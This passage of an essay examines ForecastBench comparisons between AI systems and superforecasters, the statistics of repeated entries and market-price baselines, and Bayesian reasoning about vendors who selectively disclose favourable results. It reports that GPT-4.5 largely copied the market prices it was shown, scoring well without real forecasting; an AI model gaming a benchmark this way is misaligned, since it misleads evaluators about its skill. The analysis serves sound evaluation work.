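Good Judgment replied eight days later. Its main complaint is that the human forecasts are old, so the institute is comparing AI systems that keep improving with a "frozen human baseline". The company adds that the superforecasters worked largely alone, although its own research shows that they do better in teams.

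The second part is overstated. According to Karger and colleagues, about halfway through the nine days the superforecasters could see one another's forecasts and reasoning, and discuss each question. The group was still small, averaging eight forecasts per question. Good Judgment says in *What ForecastBench Doesn't Measure (Yet)* that even its most basic service uses 16 or more people, who can update their forecasts as news arrives. The 2024 scores therefore probably understate the accuracy a paying client would get.

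A reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's October 2025 post made the opposite objection. The benchmark compares one AI system with the median of a group's forecasts, which benefits from combining them, so a system that only matches the median may be better than a typical superforecaster working alone. The comparison is less unfair to Cassi's system than to a single chatbot, because Cassi's system also combines several forecasts.

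Repeated entries are a more serious problem. Teams can submit forecasts every two weeks, using any method they like, as Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds explain in *Put your AI forecaster to the test on ForecastBench*. Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench* quotes a respondent to the institute's survey who expected that, with enough attempts, one would eventually pass the human score "by chance". Suppose 20 systems are all slightly worse than the superforecasters, by exactly one standard error. Each has a 16% chance of ranking above them by luck. If the systems' luck were independent, the chance that at least one would do so is:

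> 1 − 0.84²⁰ = 97%

The real chance is lower because the systems answer many of the same questions and often use the same language models. Still, the first AI to rank above the superforecasters is likely to have had some luck.

Early leads can also disappear. In March 2026, four Google DeepMind models ranked above the superforecasters on the preliminary leaderboard. By mid-April, after more questions had resolved, only one did. Good Judgment called this "noise in a small sample", which is plausible because a system can join the leaderboard about ten days after its first forecasts, once 225 dataset questions have resolved. By then only the one-week forecasts have come due. If the five databases supply equal numbers of questions, about 50 of them concern financial prices, and one bad week for the stock market could decide many of those at once.

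The institute says its own analysis suggests the early results are robust, and it keeps new systems off the main leaderboard for 50 days. Cassi's lead on market questions has also lasted longer than a few weeks of luck on one-week questions would explain. Dominus, the forum author who wrote *The Copier Line*, reports that Cassi first passed the superforecasters on 29 June and was ahead of them on 11 August.

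Good Judgment also doubts that the benchmark uses the right questions. Some market questions, such as whether July 2026 would be the warmest July on record, are really about data series, which suit AI. Its clients ask about subjects such as geopolitics, where data are scarce. The benchmark also leaves out conditional questions, such as what would happen to sales if a company raised its prices. Alexander spoke to people at the institute in November 2026 and reports that AI systems did significantly worse on conditional questions when the institute tested them about a year earlier. The people he spoke to thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on these questions.

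### What each side has at stake

Good Judgment sells superforecasters' predictions and owns the trademark "Superforecaster". Hatch says in *The Hype and the Evidence about AI Forecasting* that the company is also building its own AI forecasting tools. None of this makes its objections wrong, and the institute had already acknowledged the most important one, the age of the human forecasts, in its caveats.

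The company also publishes favourable comparisons of its own. The day after the US midterm elections, Good Judgment's *Superforecasters Outscored Polymarket on the 2026 Senate Races* (2026) reported a Brier score of 0.086 for superforecasters and 0.101 for the betting market on 16 races, assuming that the Democrat won an unfinished count in Alaska. Over all the races, the lead adds up to about a quarter of a point:

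> 16 × (0.101 − 0.086) = 0.24

Five races (Iowa, South Carolina, Ohio, Michigan and Kansas) together contributed 0.25, slightly more than the whole lead. In all five, the superforecasters gave the Democrat a better chance than the market did, and the Democrat won. So the result may owe more to one correct judgement, that Democrats would do better than the market expected, than to 16 separate ones. The company made the forecasts before the election but could decide afterwards whether to advertise them.

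AI companies use ForecastBench in the same way. FutureSearch (2026) advertises that its forecasting agent is "ahead of the median superforecaster on ForecastBench" but does not mention that the forecasts were made two years apart.

The institute's main answer to its critics is to collect new forecasts. It planned another round with superforecasters for autumn 2026, along with new dataset questions and questions answered with a range of possible values. On 19 November, Alexander was still citing the July post as evidence of parity. No results from the new round seem to have appeared by early December. Good Judgment fears that another single round would only "reset the clock". Hatch wants AI systems and superforecasters to answer the same questions at the same time, with the same information, and says no leading AI company has accepted his invitation. Metaculus' tournaments come close to this,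 but he doesn't regard its professionals as superforecasters.

### Does anyone beat the market price?

Good Judgment's remaining objection is that some AI systems may copy the market, a problem the institute itself discovered. In October 2025 the best AI on market questions was OpenAI's GPT-4.5, even though newer models had entered. Bastani and colleagues found that its forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with the market prices it had been shown, and that it had submitted the exact price on 26 of 122 questions.

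Copying the price needs no insight, so the price is the natural naive forecast for these questions. In August 2026 Dominus worked out what a forecaster would score by copying it:

| Forecaster | Brier Index on market questions |
|---|---|
| The institute's own AI models, not shown the price | 51.5 |
| The same models, shown the price | 68.1 |
| Copying the price shown | 70.9 |
| Copying the price on the due date | 72.3 |
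| Superforecaster median | 75.6 |
| Cassi | 76.6 |

Without the price, the institute's models scored barely better than always forecasting 50%. Seeing the price improved their scores greatly, but they would have done even better by repeating it unchanged. These models had simple instructions and no web search, so their scores are a poor guide to how Cassi would do without prices. The superforecasters also saw the prices, and one wrote that a price of 36% was "about right".

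Index scores from different dates aren't comparable. The superforecasters' score on market questions fell from 80.3 in April to 75.6 in August, although they had made no new forecasts, because the markets did worse on the newly resolved questions and the index depends on the average difficulty of all the questions. In April Good Judgment wrote that the best AI's error on market questions was about 50% larger than the superforecasters'. The same two adjusted scores, combined with August's average difficulty, would have made the difference about 33%. Comparing each forecaster with the market avoids this problem. In April the best AI was slightly less accurate than the market's due-date price, and in August Cassi was much more accurate than it.

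Dominus then tested all 527 entries that had at least 50 resolved market questions, drawing 2,000 random samples from each entry's questions to estimate how much luck could affect its average. After a correction for the number of tests, 442 entries were significantly worse than the market and none was significantly better.

The correction, called Benjamini-Hochberg, aims to keep false findings to about 5% of all the findings reported. It ranks the p-values from smallest to largest and compares each with a threshold that rises down the list:

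> Threshold for the smallest p-value: 5% × 1 / 527 = 0.0095%  
> Threshold for the 43rd smallest: 5% × 43 / 527 = 0.41%

Cassi had the strongest result, with a p-value of 0.4%. That result would have counted as statistically significant only if about 42 other entries had done as well, and none had.

The 442 were tested against the price on the due date, although Dominus describes them as scoring worse than the price they were shown. The due-date price was ten days newer and more accurate, so an entry that copied the price it was shown would usually have scored slightly worse than it. The institute told Dominus that the newer price is the right reference because systems on the main leaderboard can look it up. Against the price shown, 204 of the 273 entries on the published leaderboard scored no better than they would have by copying it, though Dominus didn't test how many of those shortfalls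 were significant.

### Two entries tested on their own

Without the correction, two entries did significantly better than the market:

| | Adjusted score | 95% interval | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cassi | −0.0220 | −0.0403 to −0.0055 | 0.004 |
| Superforecaster median | −0.0173 | −0.0354 to −0.0016 | 0.017 |

The correction allows for a search through 527 entries, but someone who names one entry in advance and tests only that entry has run one test. Dominus argues that these two count as named in advance because, weeks earlier, the institute had singled out Cassi and Good Judgment had defended the superforecasters. Both p-values stay below 5% even when doubled to allow for two tests.

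The argument is convincing for the superforecasters. The institute built the benchmark around them in 2024, before anyone knew how they would score. On the 57 market questions from their round that have resolved, their Brier score was 0.083, compared with 0.100 for the market, which gives them a skill score of 0.17 relative to the market price.

It is weaker for Cassi, which the institute named in July because it ranked first among the AI systems. Dominus' test in August probably relied on many of the same resolved questions. Picking the top system and then testing it on the results that put it first is still a search for the best result, even if one person picks and another runs the test. Cassi's forecasts on questions that resolved after the July announcement would be a fairer test, but Dominus doesn't report them separately.

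Cassi can match the superforecasters without having proved that it beats the market, because those are different comparisons. On market questions, Cassi's adjusted score is 0.0047 better than the superforecasters'. The intervals in the table imply a standard error of about 0.012 for that difference, so it is too small to show which forecasts better.

The superforecasters' lead over the market is also small and uncertain. Their interval runs almost to zero, so a system could score inside it and still be too close to the market price to tell apart. For example, a new system with an adjusted score of −0.005 and an interval as wide as Cassi's would be statistically indistinguishable from both the superforecasters and someone who copied the due-date price.

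## How far should one favourable window move a belief?

Someone who reads the vendor's "6 of 8" already has some idea of how likely such a system is to have skill. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for revising a probability in the light of new evidence, tells the reader how much to change it. The rule is simplest in odds, the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false:

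> New odds of skill = old odds of skill × likelihood ratio

The likelihood ratio is the probability of the report if the system has skill, divided by the probability of the report if it has none. A ratio above 1 raises the odds that the system has skill, and a ratio of 1 leaves them unchanged.

To calculate the ratio, the reader has to assume how often a skilled system would beat management. Suppose management forecasts about as well as a good naive forecast, and a skilled system forecasts more accurately than management in 65% of quarters. That system would have a 43% chance of winning at least 6 of 8 quarters, compared with 14.5% for a system with no advantage. If the reader starts with a 20% belief in skill, the starting odds are 0.2 / 0.8, or 0.25.

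> Likelihood ratio: 42.8% / 14.5% = 3.0  
> New odds: 0.25 × 2.96 = 0.74  
> New probability: 0.74 / 1.74 = 43%

The reader's belief has more than doubled, but the system still probably has no skill. (It is a coincidence that 43% appears twice.)

The result also depends on how much the reader expects skill to help. If skilled systems win only 55% of quarters, the ratio is 1.5 and the belief rises to 28%. If they win 75%, the ratio is 4.7 and the belief rises to 54%.

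These figures apply only if the vendor fixed the window in advance. If it looked at five independent windows and published the best, the reader learns only that at least one of the five contained six or more wins.

> With skill: 1 − 0.572⁵ = 94%  
> Without skill: 1 − 0.855⁵ = 54%  
> Likelihood ratio: 94% / 54% = 1.7

A skilled system would almost certainly have produced a favourable window, but so would most unskilled systems if they had five chances. With twenty chances, skilled and unskilled systems are almost equally likely to produce one.

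| How the vendor chose the window | Likelihood ratio | Belief starting from 5% | From 20% | From 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed in advance | 3.0 | 13% | 43% | 75% |
| Best of five | 1.7 | 8% | 30% | 63% |
| Best of twenty | 1.05 | 5% | 21% | 51% |

*Bayesian Persuasion with Selective Disclosure* (2026), a theoretical paper, models a sender who can run extra experiments in private and show only some of the results. A receiver who takes the disclosed results at face value holds what the paper calls the "naive belief", which can differ from the belief of someone who suspects that the sender is hiding other results. If the vendor picked the best of twenty windows, the naive belief is 43% and the correct one is 21%.

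### When the opponent is weak

The calculation so far has assumed that a system must have skill to beat management regularly. But management may forecast worse than a naive forecast, especially if its numbers are sales targets or cautious guidance. A system with no skill could then also beat it in 65% of quarters.

Suppose the reader starts by giving skill a 20% chance, a weak opponent 30% and no edge of any kind 50%. Skill and a weak opponent both produce at least six wins 43% of the time, so after a window fixed in advance the probability of skill is:

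> (0.20 × 0.428) / (0.20 × 0.428 + 0.30 × 0.428 + 0.50 × 0.145) = 30%

| Explanation | Before the report | After a fixed window | After the best of five |
|---|---|---|---|
| The system has skill | 20% | 30% | 25% |
| The opponent is weak | 30% | 45% | 38% |
| No edge | 50% | 25% | 37% |

The report mainly lowers the probability of "no edge", and it raises the probability of a weak opponent more than that of skill. Skill and a weak opponent make wins over management equally likely, so however many wins there are, a weak opponent remains one and a half times as likely as skill. Even if the system beat management in 80 quarters out of 80, the probability of skill could not rise above 40%.

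Scoring a naive forecast on the same quarters can help distinguish a skilled system from one that only had a weak opponent. A skilled system should beat the naive forecast in about 65% of quarters, and the other in about half. If the system also wins at least 6 of 8 quarters against the naive forecast, the probability that it is skilled rises from 30% to 56%. If it wins 3 or fewer, the probability falls to 11%. The 56% and 11% are both a little too extreme because they treat the two comparisons as independent evidence, when a lucky quarter helps the system against both opponents.

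The buyer's earlier test belongs with the discouraging case, because the growth rule had a smaller average error than the system.

### Should silence count against the vendor?

The vendor's report didn't include a naive forecast or results from any other window. In *Good News and Bad News*, Milgrom (1981) analysed a salesman who can withhold facts about a product but can't lie. He found that a sensible buyer should assume the worst about whatever the salesman leaves out, so the salesman will disclose everything that matters.

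Suppose every vendor has scored its system over the same eight quarters, and every buyer knows this. A vendor with eight wins will publish them. Buyers can infer that a silent vendor has at most seven wins, so a vendor with seven does better by publishing than by being grouped with vendors that did worse. The same reasoning applies to a vendor with six, and so on down, until only vendors with no wins have nothing to gain from publishing. Vagueness doesn't help either, because a buyer who hears "at least six" should assume exactly six.

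Real vendors often stay silent without buyers assuming the worst. Milgrom pointed out that his result needs the extreme assumption that the buyer can check the statement "I have reported everything I know". Gao (2022), in *Inference from Selectively Disclosed Data*, observes that it is easier to verify that data are real than that they are complete. Gao also describes earlier work by Dye and by Jung and Kwon, who studied sellers that may have no evidence. A seller with a bad result can then stay silent and be mistaken for one with no result.

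For example, suppose that half of all vendors have never compared their system with anything, and 35% of those systems have skill. A quarter of vendors have a good result, which means a 60% chance of skill, and a quarter have a bad one, which means 10%. If only those with good results publish, the chance that a silent vendor's system has skill is:

> (50 × 35% + 25 × 10%) / 75 = 27%

If every vendor had a test result, a reader should give a vendor that published nothing a 10% chance of being skilled. But some vendors never ran a test, and readers can't tell them from vendors that withheld bad results. This helps the vendors with bad results and hurts those that never ran a test.

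Gao's model covers sellers with large amounts of data who can drop any observations they like. Honest sellers with little data lose out because buyers suspect them of hiding something even though they show everything. Sellers with a lot of data and a poor product gain. If a buyer can't tell how much each seller has left out, a start-up with one customer and eight quarters of results may therefore find it harder to convince the buyer than a large vendor with twenty customers would.

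How much a missing naive forecast counts against a vendor depends on how often vendors report one. Suppose half of the vendors with skilled systems would report how a naive forecast did, but only 10% of other vendors would. The likelihood ratio for leaving it out is 0.5 / 0.9, or 0.56, which would lower the probability of skill from 30% to 19%. If only 10% of skilled vendors and 2% of the others would report one, the ratio is 0.92 and the probability falls only to 28%. Neither of the two real claims discussed at the start, from C3 AI and Jain, included a naive forecast. Where hardly anyone reports one, its absence is weak evidence. A vendor's refusal to supply one when a buyer asks is a much stronger reason for suspicion.

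### The best that the vendor could find

Milgrom also considered a salesman who has many facts but can present only a few. In one equilibrium (an outcome in which neither side gains by changing its behaviour), the salesman presents his most favourable facts, and the buyer assumes that the hidden ones are no better than the worst one presented.

This makes the vendor's report look worse than the earlier table suggests. That table used the probability of *at least* six wins, as if the reader knew only that some window had reached six. But the vendor reported exactly six, so if it searched twenty independent windows for the highest count, none of them contained seven or eight wins.

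> Best of twenty is exactly six, with skill: 2.5%  
> Best of twenty is exactly six, without skill: 44.5%  
> Likelihood ratio: 2.5% / 44.5% = 0.055

If the reported window was the best of twenty, a 20% belief that the system is skilled should fall to about 1%, because a skilled system with twenty chances would almost always have produced a better one. With five windows instead of twenty, the likelihood ratio is 0.89 and the belief falls only to 18%.

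A buyer rarely knows enough to draw this conclusion. The vendor may have stopped looking once it found a window with six wins, or chosen a recent window with six wins over an older one with seven. Still, if a vendor with many customers publishes a mediocre result as its showcase, the buyer should wonder whether the results for other customers were worse.

Sellers who can choose only when the record starts have less freedom. *Disclosure Games with Large Evidence Spaces* (2019) models a seller that can hide its older results but not its recent ones. In that model, a seller whose record runs loss, win, loss has no start date that shows more wins than losses, and it does no better than a seller with no results. If every seller chose the start date with the largest lead of wins over losses, buyers would discount these records so heavily that some sellers would gain by showing everything.

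### Can selected evidence be better than random evidence?

Selected evidence can be more useful than random evidence. In *Strategic Sample Selection*, Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2021) compared the highest results from a larger set with the same number of random ones. They found some conditions under which the selected results always help the person deciding, and others under which they always hurt. A University of Copenhagen summary of the research, *Strategic Sample Selection Benefitting a Decision Maker*, gives the example of an examiner who could ask questions at random or let the candidate choose favourites from a longer list.

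Selection helps when the luck in the results follows a normal distribution, or bell curve. Suppose a system's average lead over management in any window equals its true advantage plus normally distributed luck with a standard deviation of 2 points.

| What the vendor reports | Average overstatement | Remaining spread |
|---|---|---|
| One window picked at random | 0 points | 2.0 points |
| The best of five | 2.3 points | 1.3 points |
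| The average of all five | 0 points | 0.9 points |

The best of five windows overstates the true advantage by 2.3 points on average, but it varies less than a random window does because very large values are rare on a bell curve. A buyer who knows there were five windows can subtract 2.3 points and get a better estimate of the true advantage than one random window would give. The average of all five would be better still.

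The buyer has to know the number of windows. If there were twenty, the average overstatement is 3.7 points, and subtracting 2.3 leaves the estimate 1.4 points too high. The distribution of luck also matters. If an occasional quarter produces an enormous lead by chance, the lead in the best window can vary more than the lead in a randomly chosen one, which makes the best window weaker evidence.

Win counts, by contrast, lose their value because they can't go above eight. In *The Selective Disclosure of Evidence*, Farina, Fréchette and colleagues (2026) prove that when results can take only a limited number of values, showing the best few becomes worthless as the number of results to choose from grows. Across a thousand independent windows, a system with no skill would have a 98% chance of getting eight wins out of eight in at least one.

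They also found that a weak report can be more revealing when the seller had more results to choose from. Such a seller reports a poor result less often, so a poor result is stronger evidence of a poor product. This is why six wins can count so heavily against a vendor that searched twenty windows.

### Do people discount enough?

Farina and colleagues tested the theory on 414 students at two New York universities. In each round, a sender saw the colour of an urn and some balls drawn from it. In a red urn 45% of the balls had the letter A, compared with 10% in a yellow one. The sender could show a receiver one or three of the drawn balls, depending on the version of the game, and the receiver then estimated the chance that the urn was red. Senders earned more for higher estimates, and receivers earned more for accurate ones.

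If the sender has only one ball and it is an A, the chance of red is 45 / (45 + 10), or 82%. But a sender with 50 balls will almost certainly have an A to show, whichever urn the balls came from, so if every sender showed the best ball, the correct estimate would be about 50%. The students' average estimate fell from 82% with one ball to 64% with 50, so they allowed for selection, but not enough.

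The correct answer in practice was a little above 50%, because a minority of senders avoided showing good balls from a yellow urn even though it cost them money. Farina and colleagues accounted for this and still found that receivers who saw one ball out of 50 were about 10 points too optimistic. If some vendors have similar scruples, their results deserve a little more trust than the theory implies, but a buyer can't easily tell which vendors those are.

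The students knew exactly how many balls the sender had, but a buyer usually doesn't know how many windows a vendor had to choose from. The students also saw the full answer after every round. Jin, Luca and Martin (2021), in *Is No News (Perceived As) Bad News?*, found that without repeated feedback, many people are not sceptical enough about information a sender withholds. A company that buys a forecasting system every few years gets very little of that feedback.

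Professional experience may not stop people from overlooking selection. *Selection Neglect in Mutual Fund Advertisements* (Koehler and Mercer, 2009) found that fund companies advertise their better performers, with median ranks between the 79th and 100th percentiles. In experiments, both novice investors and financial professionals responded to such figures as if they were typical of all the company's funds.

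### Where should the prior come from?

The starting belief, or prior, often matters more than the report. A favourable window fixed in advance moves a reader who started at 5% to 13%, and one who started at 50% to 75%. The prior should come from evidence other than the vendor's report, or the reader will count the same result twice.

Records of similar methods on similar tasks are a good starting point for a prior. In the competition to forecast Walmart's sales, at most 16% of the serious entrants beat exponential smoothing. Some vendors employ better forecasters than the typical entrant, and language models have improved greatly since 2020, so 20% is a reasonable prior for a system that nobody outside the vendor has tested. A reader who knows the vendor's engineers might choose a higher prior.

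Tournament results justify a much higher prior for the best AI systems on questions about public events. These systems have come close enough to top human forecasters on Metaculus and ForecastBench that a reader should expect a leading one to have skill on a new question about an election or a central bank. One more favourable window then changes the reader's belief little, because the reader already believes most of what it could show.

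A company's internal figures are a separate matter, because the best clues to next quarter's revenue may be a delayed contract or a planned price change, which the system can't find on the web. Alexander writes that researchers still need to learn how AI forecasters' success declines on less traditional questions, such as those about progress in AI itself. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Problem (one of a set of famous open questions in mathematics) that year. He treats this as one of a series of underestimates, in a field with abundant public information.

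Suppose there is a 90% chance that the vendor's system is excellent on public questions, and that 25% of such systems are also skilled at forecasting internal revenue, compared with 10% of other systems.

> Prior for internal revenue: 0.9 × 25% + 0.1 × 10% = 23.5%

If the reader were only 50% sure that the system was excellent on public questions, the prior would be 17.5%, so the tournament record adds only 6 points. The 25% matters far more, and it is a guess. Access to the company's order book and sales pipeline might raise the 25% considerably, but public tournaments don't test the effect of that access.

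The reader also needs a prior probability that the opponent is weak. A prior of 30% is too low if "management's forecast" is a sales target, and far too high if it comes from a finance team that has no incentive to shade it and has beaten a naive forecast for years.

### Registration, complete records and large margins

A vendor can make its report more persuasive by registering the comparison in advance, which means telling the buyer or the public which quarters, opponent and error measure it will use. If the vendor would otherwise have picked the best of five windows, registration raises the likelihood ratio from 1.7 to 3.0. Registration works only if outsiders can see every comparison the vendor has registered. Otherwise, the vendor could register one with each of twenty customers and advertise only the best.

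Registering the forecasts themselves before each quarter also rules out leakage, where the system has already seen the results it is supposed to predict. Suppose the eight quarters were a backtest, and the reader thinks there is a 10% chance that leakage occurred and would let the system win 90% of quarters. If the reader takes that 10% from the 50% they had assigned to "no edge", the probability of skill after the report is 23% instead of 30%.

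Vendors may benefit from giving up the ability to choose which results they report. Di Tillio, Ottaviani and Sørensen (2017), in *Persuasion Bias in Science*, describe a researcher who privately tests a treatment at two sites and reports only the better result. In their simplest example, the treatment has a 50% chance of working at each site. After the top result from a single honest test, an evaluator should expect it to work at 75% of sites. If the researcher chose the better of two tests, the figure is 71%. An evaluator who needs 73% would accept the honest result and reject the selected one. The researcher then never gets approval, and the evaluator misses treatments worth having, so both would gain from a procedure that prevents the choice. A less demanding evaluator may instead learn more from selected results, because a bad result is stronger evidence against the treatment when it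 was the better of two.

A complete record removes the need to guess how many windows the vendor searched. If skilled systems win 65% of quarters and others win 50%, each win multiplies the odds of skill by 0.65 / 0.5, or 1.3, and each loss multiplies them by 0.35 / 0.5, or 0.7. On its own, a record of exactly six wins and two losses has a ratio of 2.4. (The earlier figure of 3.0 also covered the chance of seven or eight wins.) If the vendor then reveals another eight quarters, the ratio could go either way:

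| Wins in the other eight quarters | Complete record | Likelihood ratio | Belief starting from 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 12 of 16 | 5.6 | 58% |
| 4 | 10 of 16 | 1.6 | 29% |
| 2 | 8 of 16 | 0.47 | 11% |

These beliefs are again based on the assumption that management's forecasts are at least as good as naive ones. Even nine wins in 16 would be slight evidence against skill, because a skilled system should win more often than that.

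Seeing part of a vendor's record may not be enough to judge its skill. In the experiment by Farina and colleagues, when senders had 10 balls to choose from, letting them show three instead of one raised the correlation between the urn's colour and the receivers' estimates from 0.26 to 0.62. When they had 50 balls to choose from, the correlation went from 0.23 to 0.15, a change that could easily be chance. So a vendor that shows three windows out of hundreds has done little to reassure a buyer.

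A large winning margin can still be strong evidence even if the vendor searched many windows to find it. Eight wins out of eight have a likelihood ratio of 8.2 if the vendor fixed the window in advance, and 6.3 if it searched twenty independent windows for a perfect one. After that search, the perfect window would raise the belief from 20% to 61%. A window of at least six wins, found in the same way, would raise it only to 21%.

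The size of each win is also evidence. In the buyer's quarterly table, the system's average lead was 2 points, and the differences had a standard deviation of 2.5 points. If the differences follow a bell curve with that spread, a system that wins 65% of quarters has a true advantage of about 1 point. The eight differences are 6.8 times as probable with that advantage as with none, whereas the win count alone gives a ratio of 2.4. If the buyer allows for having estimated the spread from the same eight quarters, the 6.8 falls to 4.0. A ratio of 4.0 raises a prior belief of 20% to 50%.

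Beating management's forecast by a large margin doesn't rule out that management's forecast was poor, since a sales target can be far off every quarter. The margin over a good naive forecast matters most, but even that can be so large that it suggests a mistake. Suppose the reader initially thinks skill is five times as likely as leakage, and the vendor then reports an error 90% below the naive forecast's. If leakage is 50 times as likely as skill to produce such a result, leakage is now ten times as likely as skill to be the explanation.
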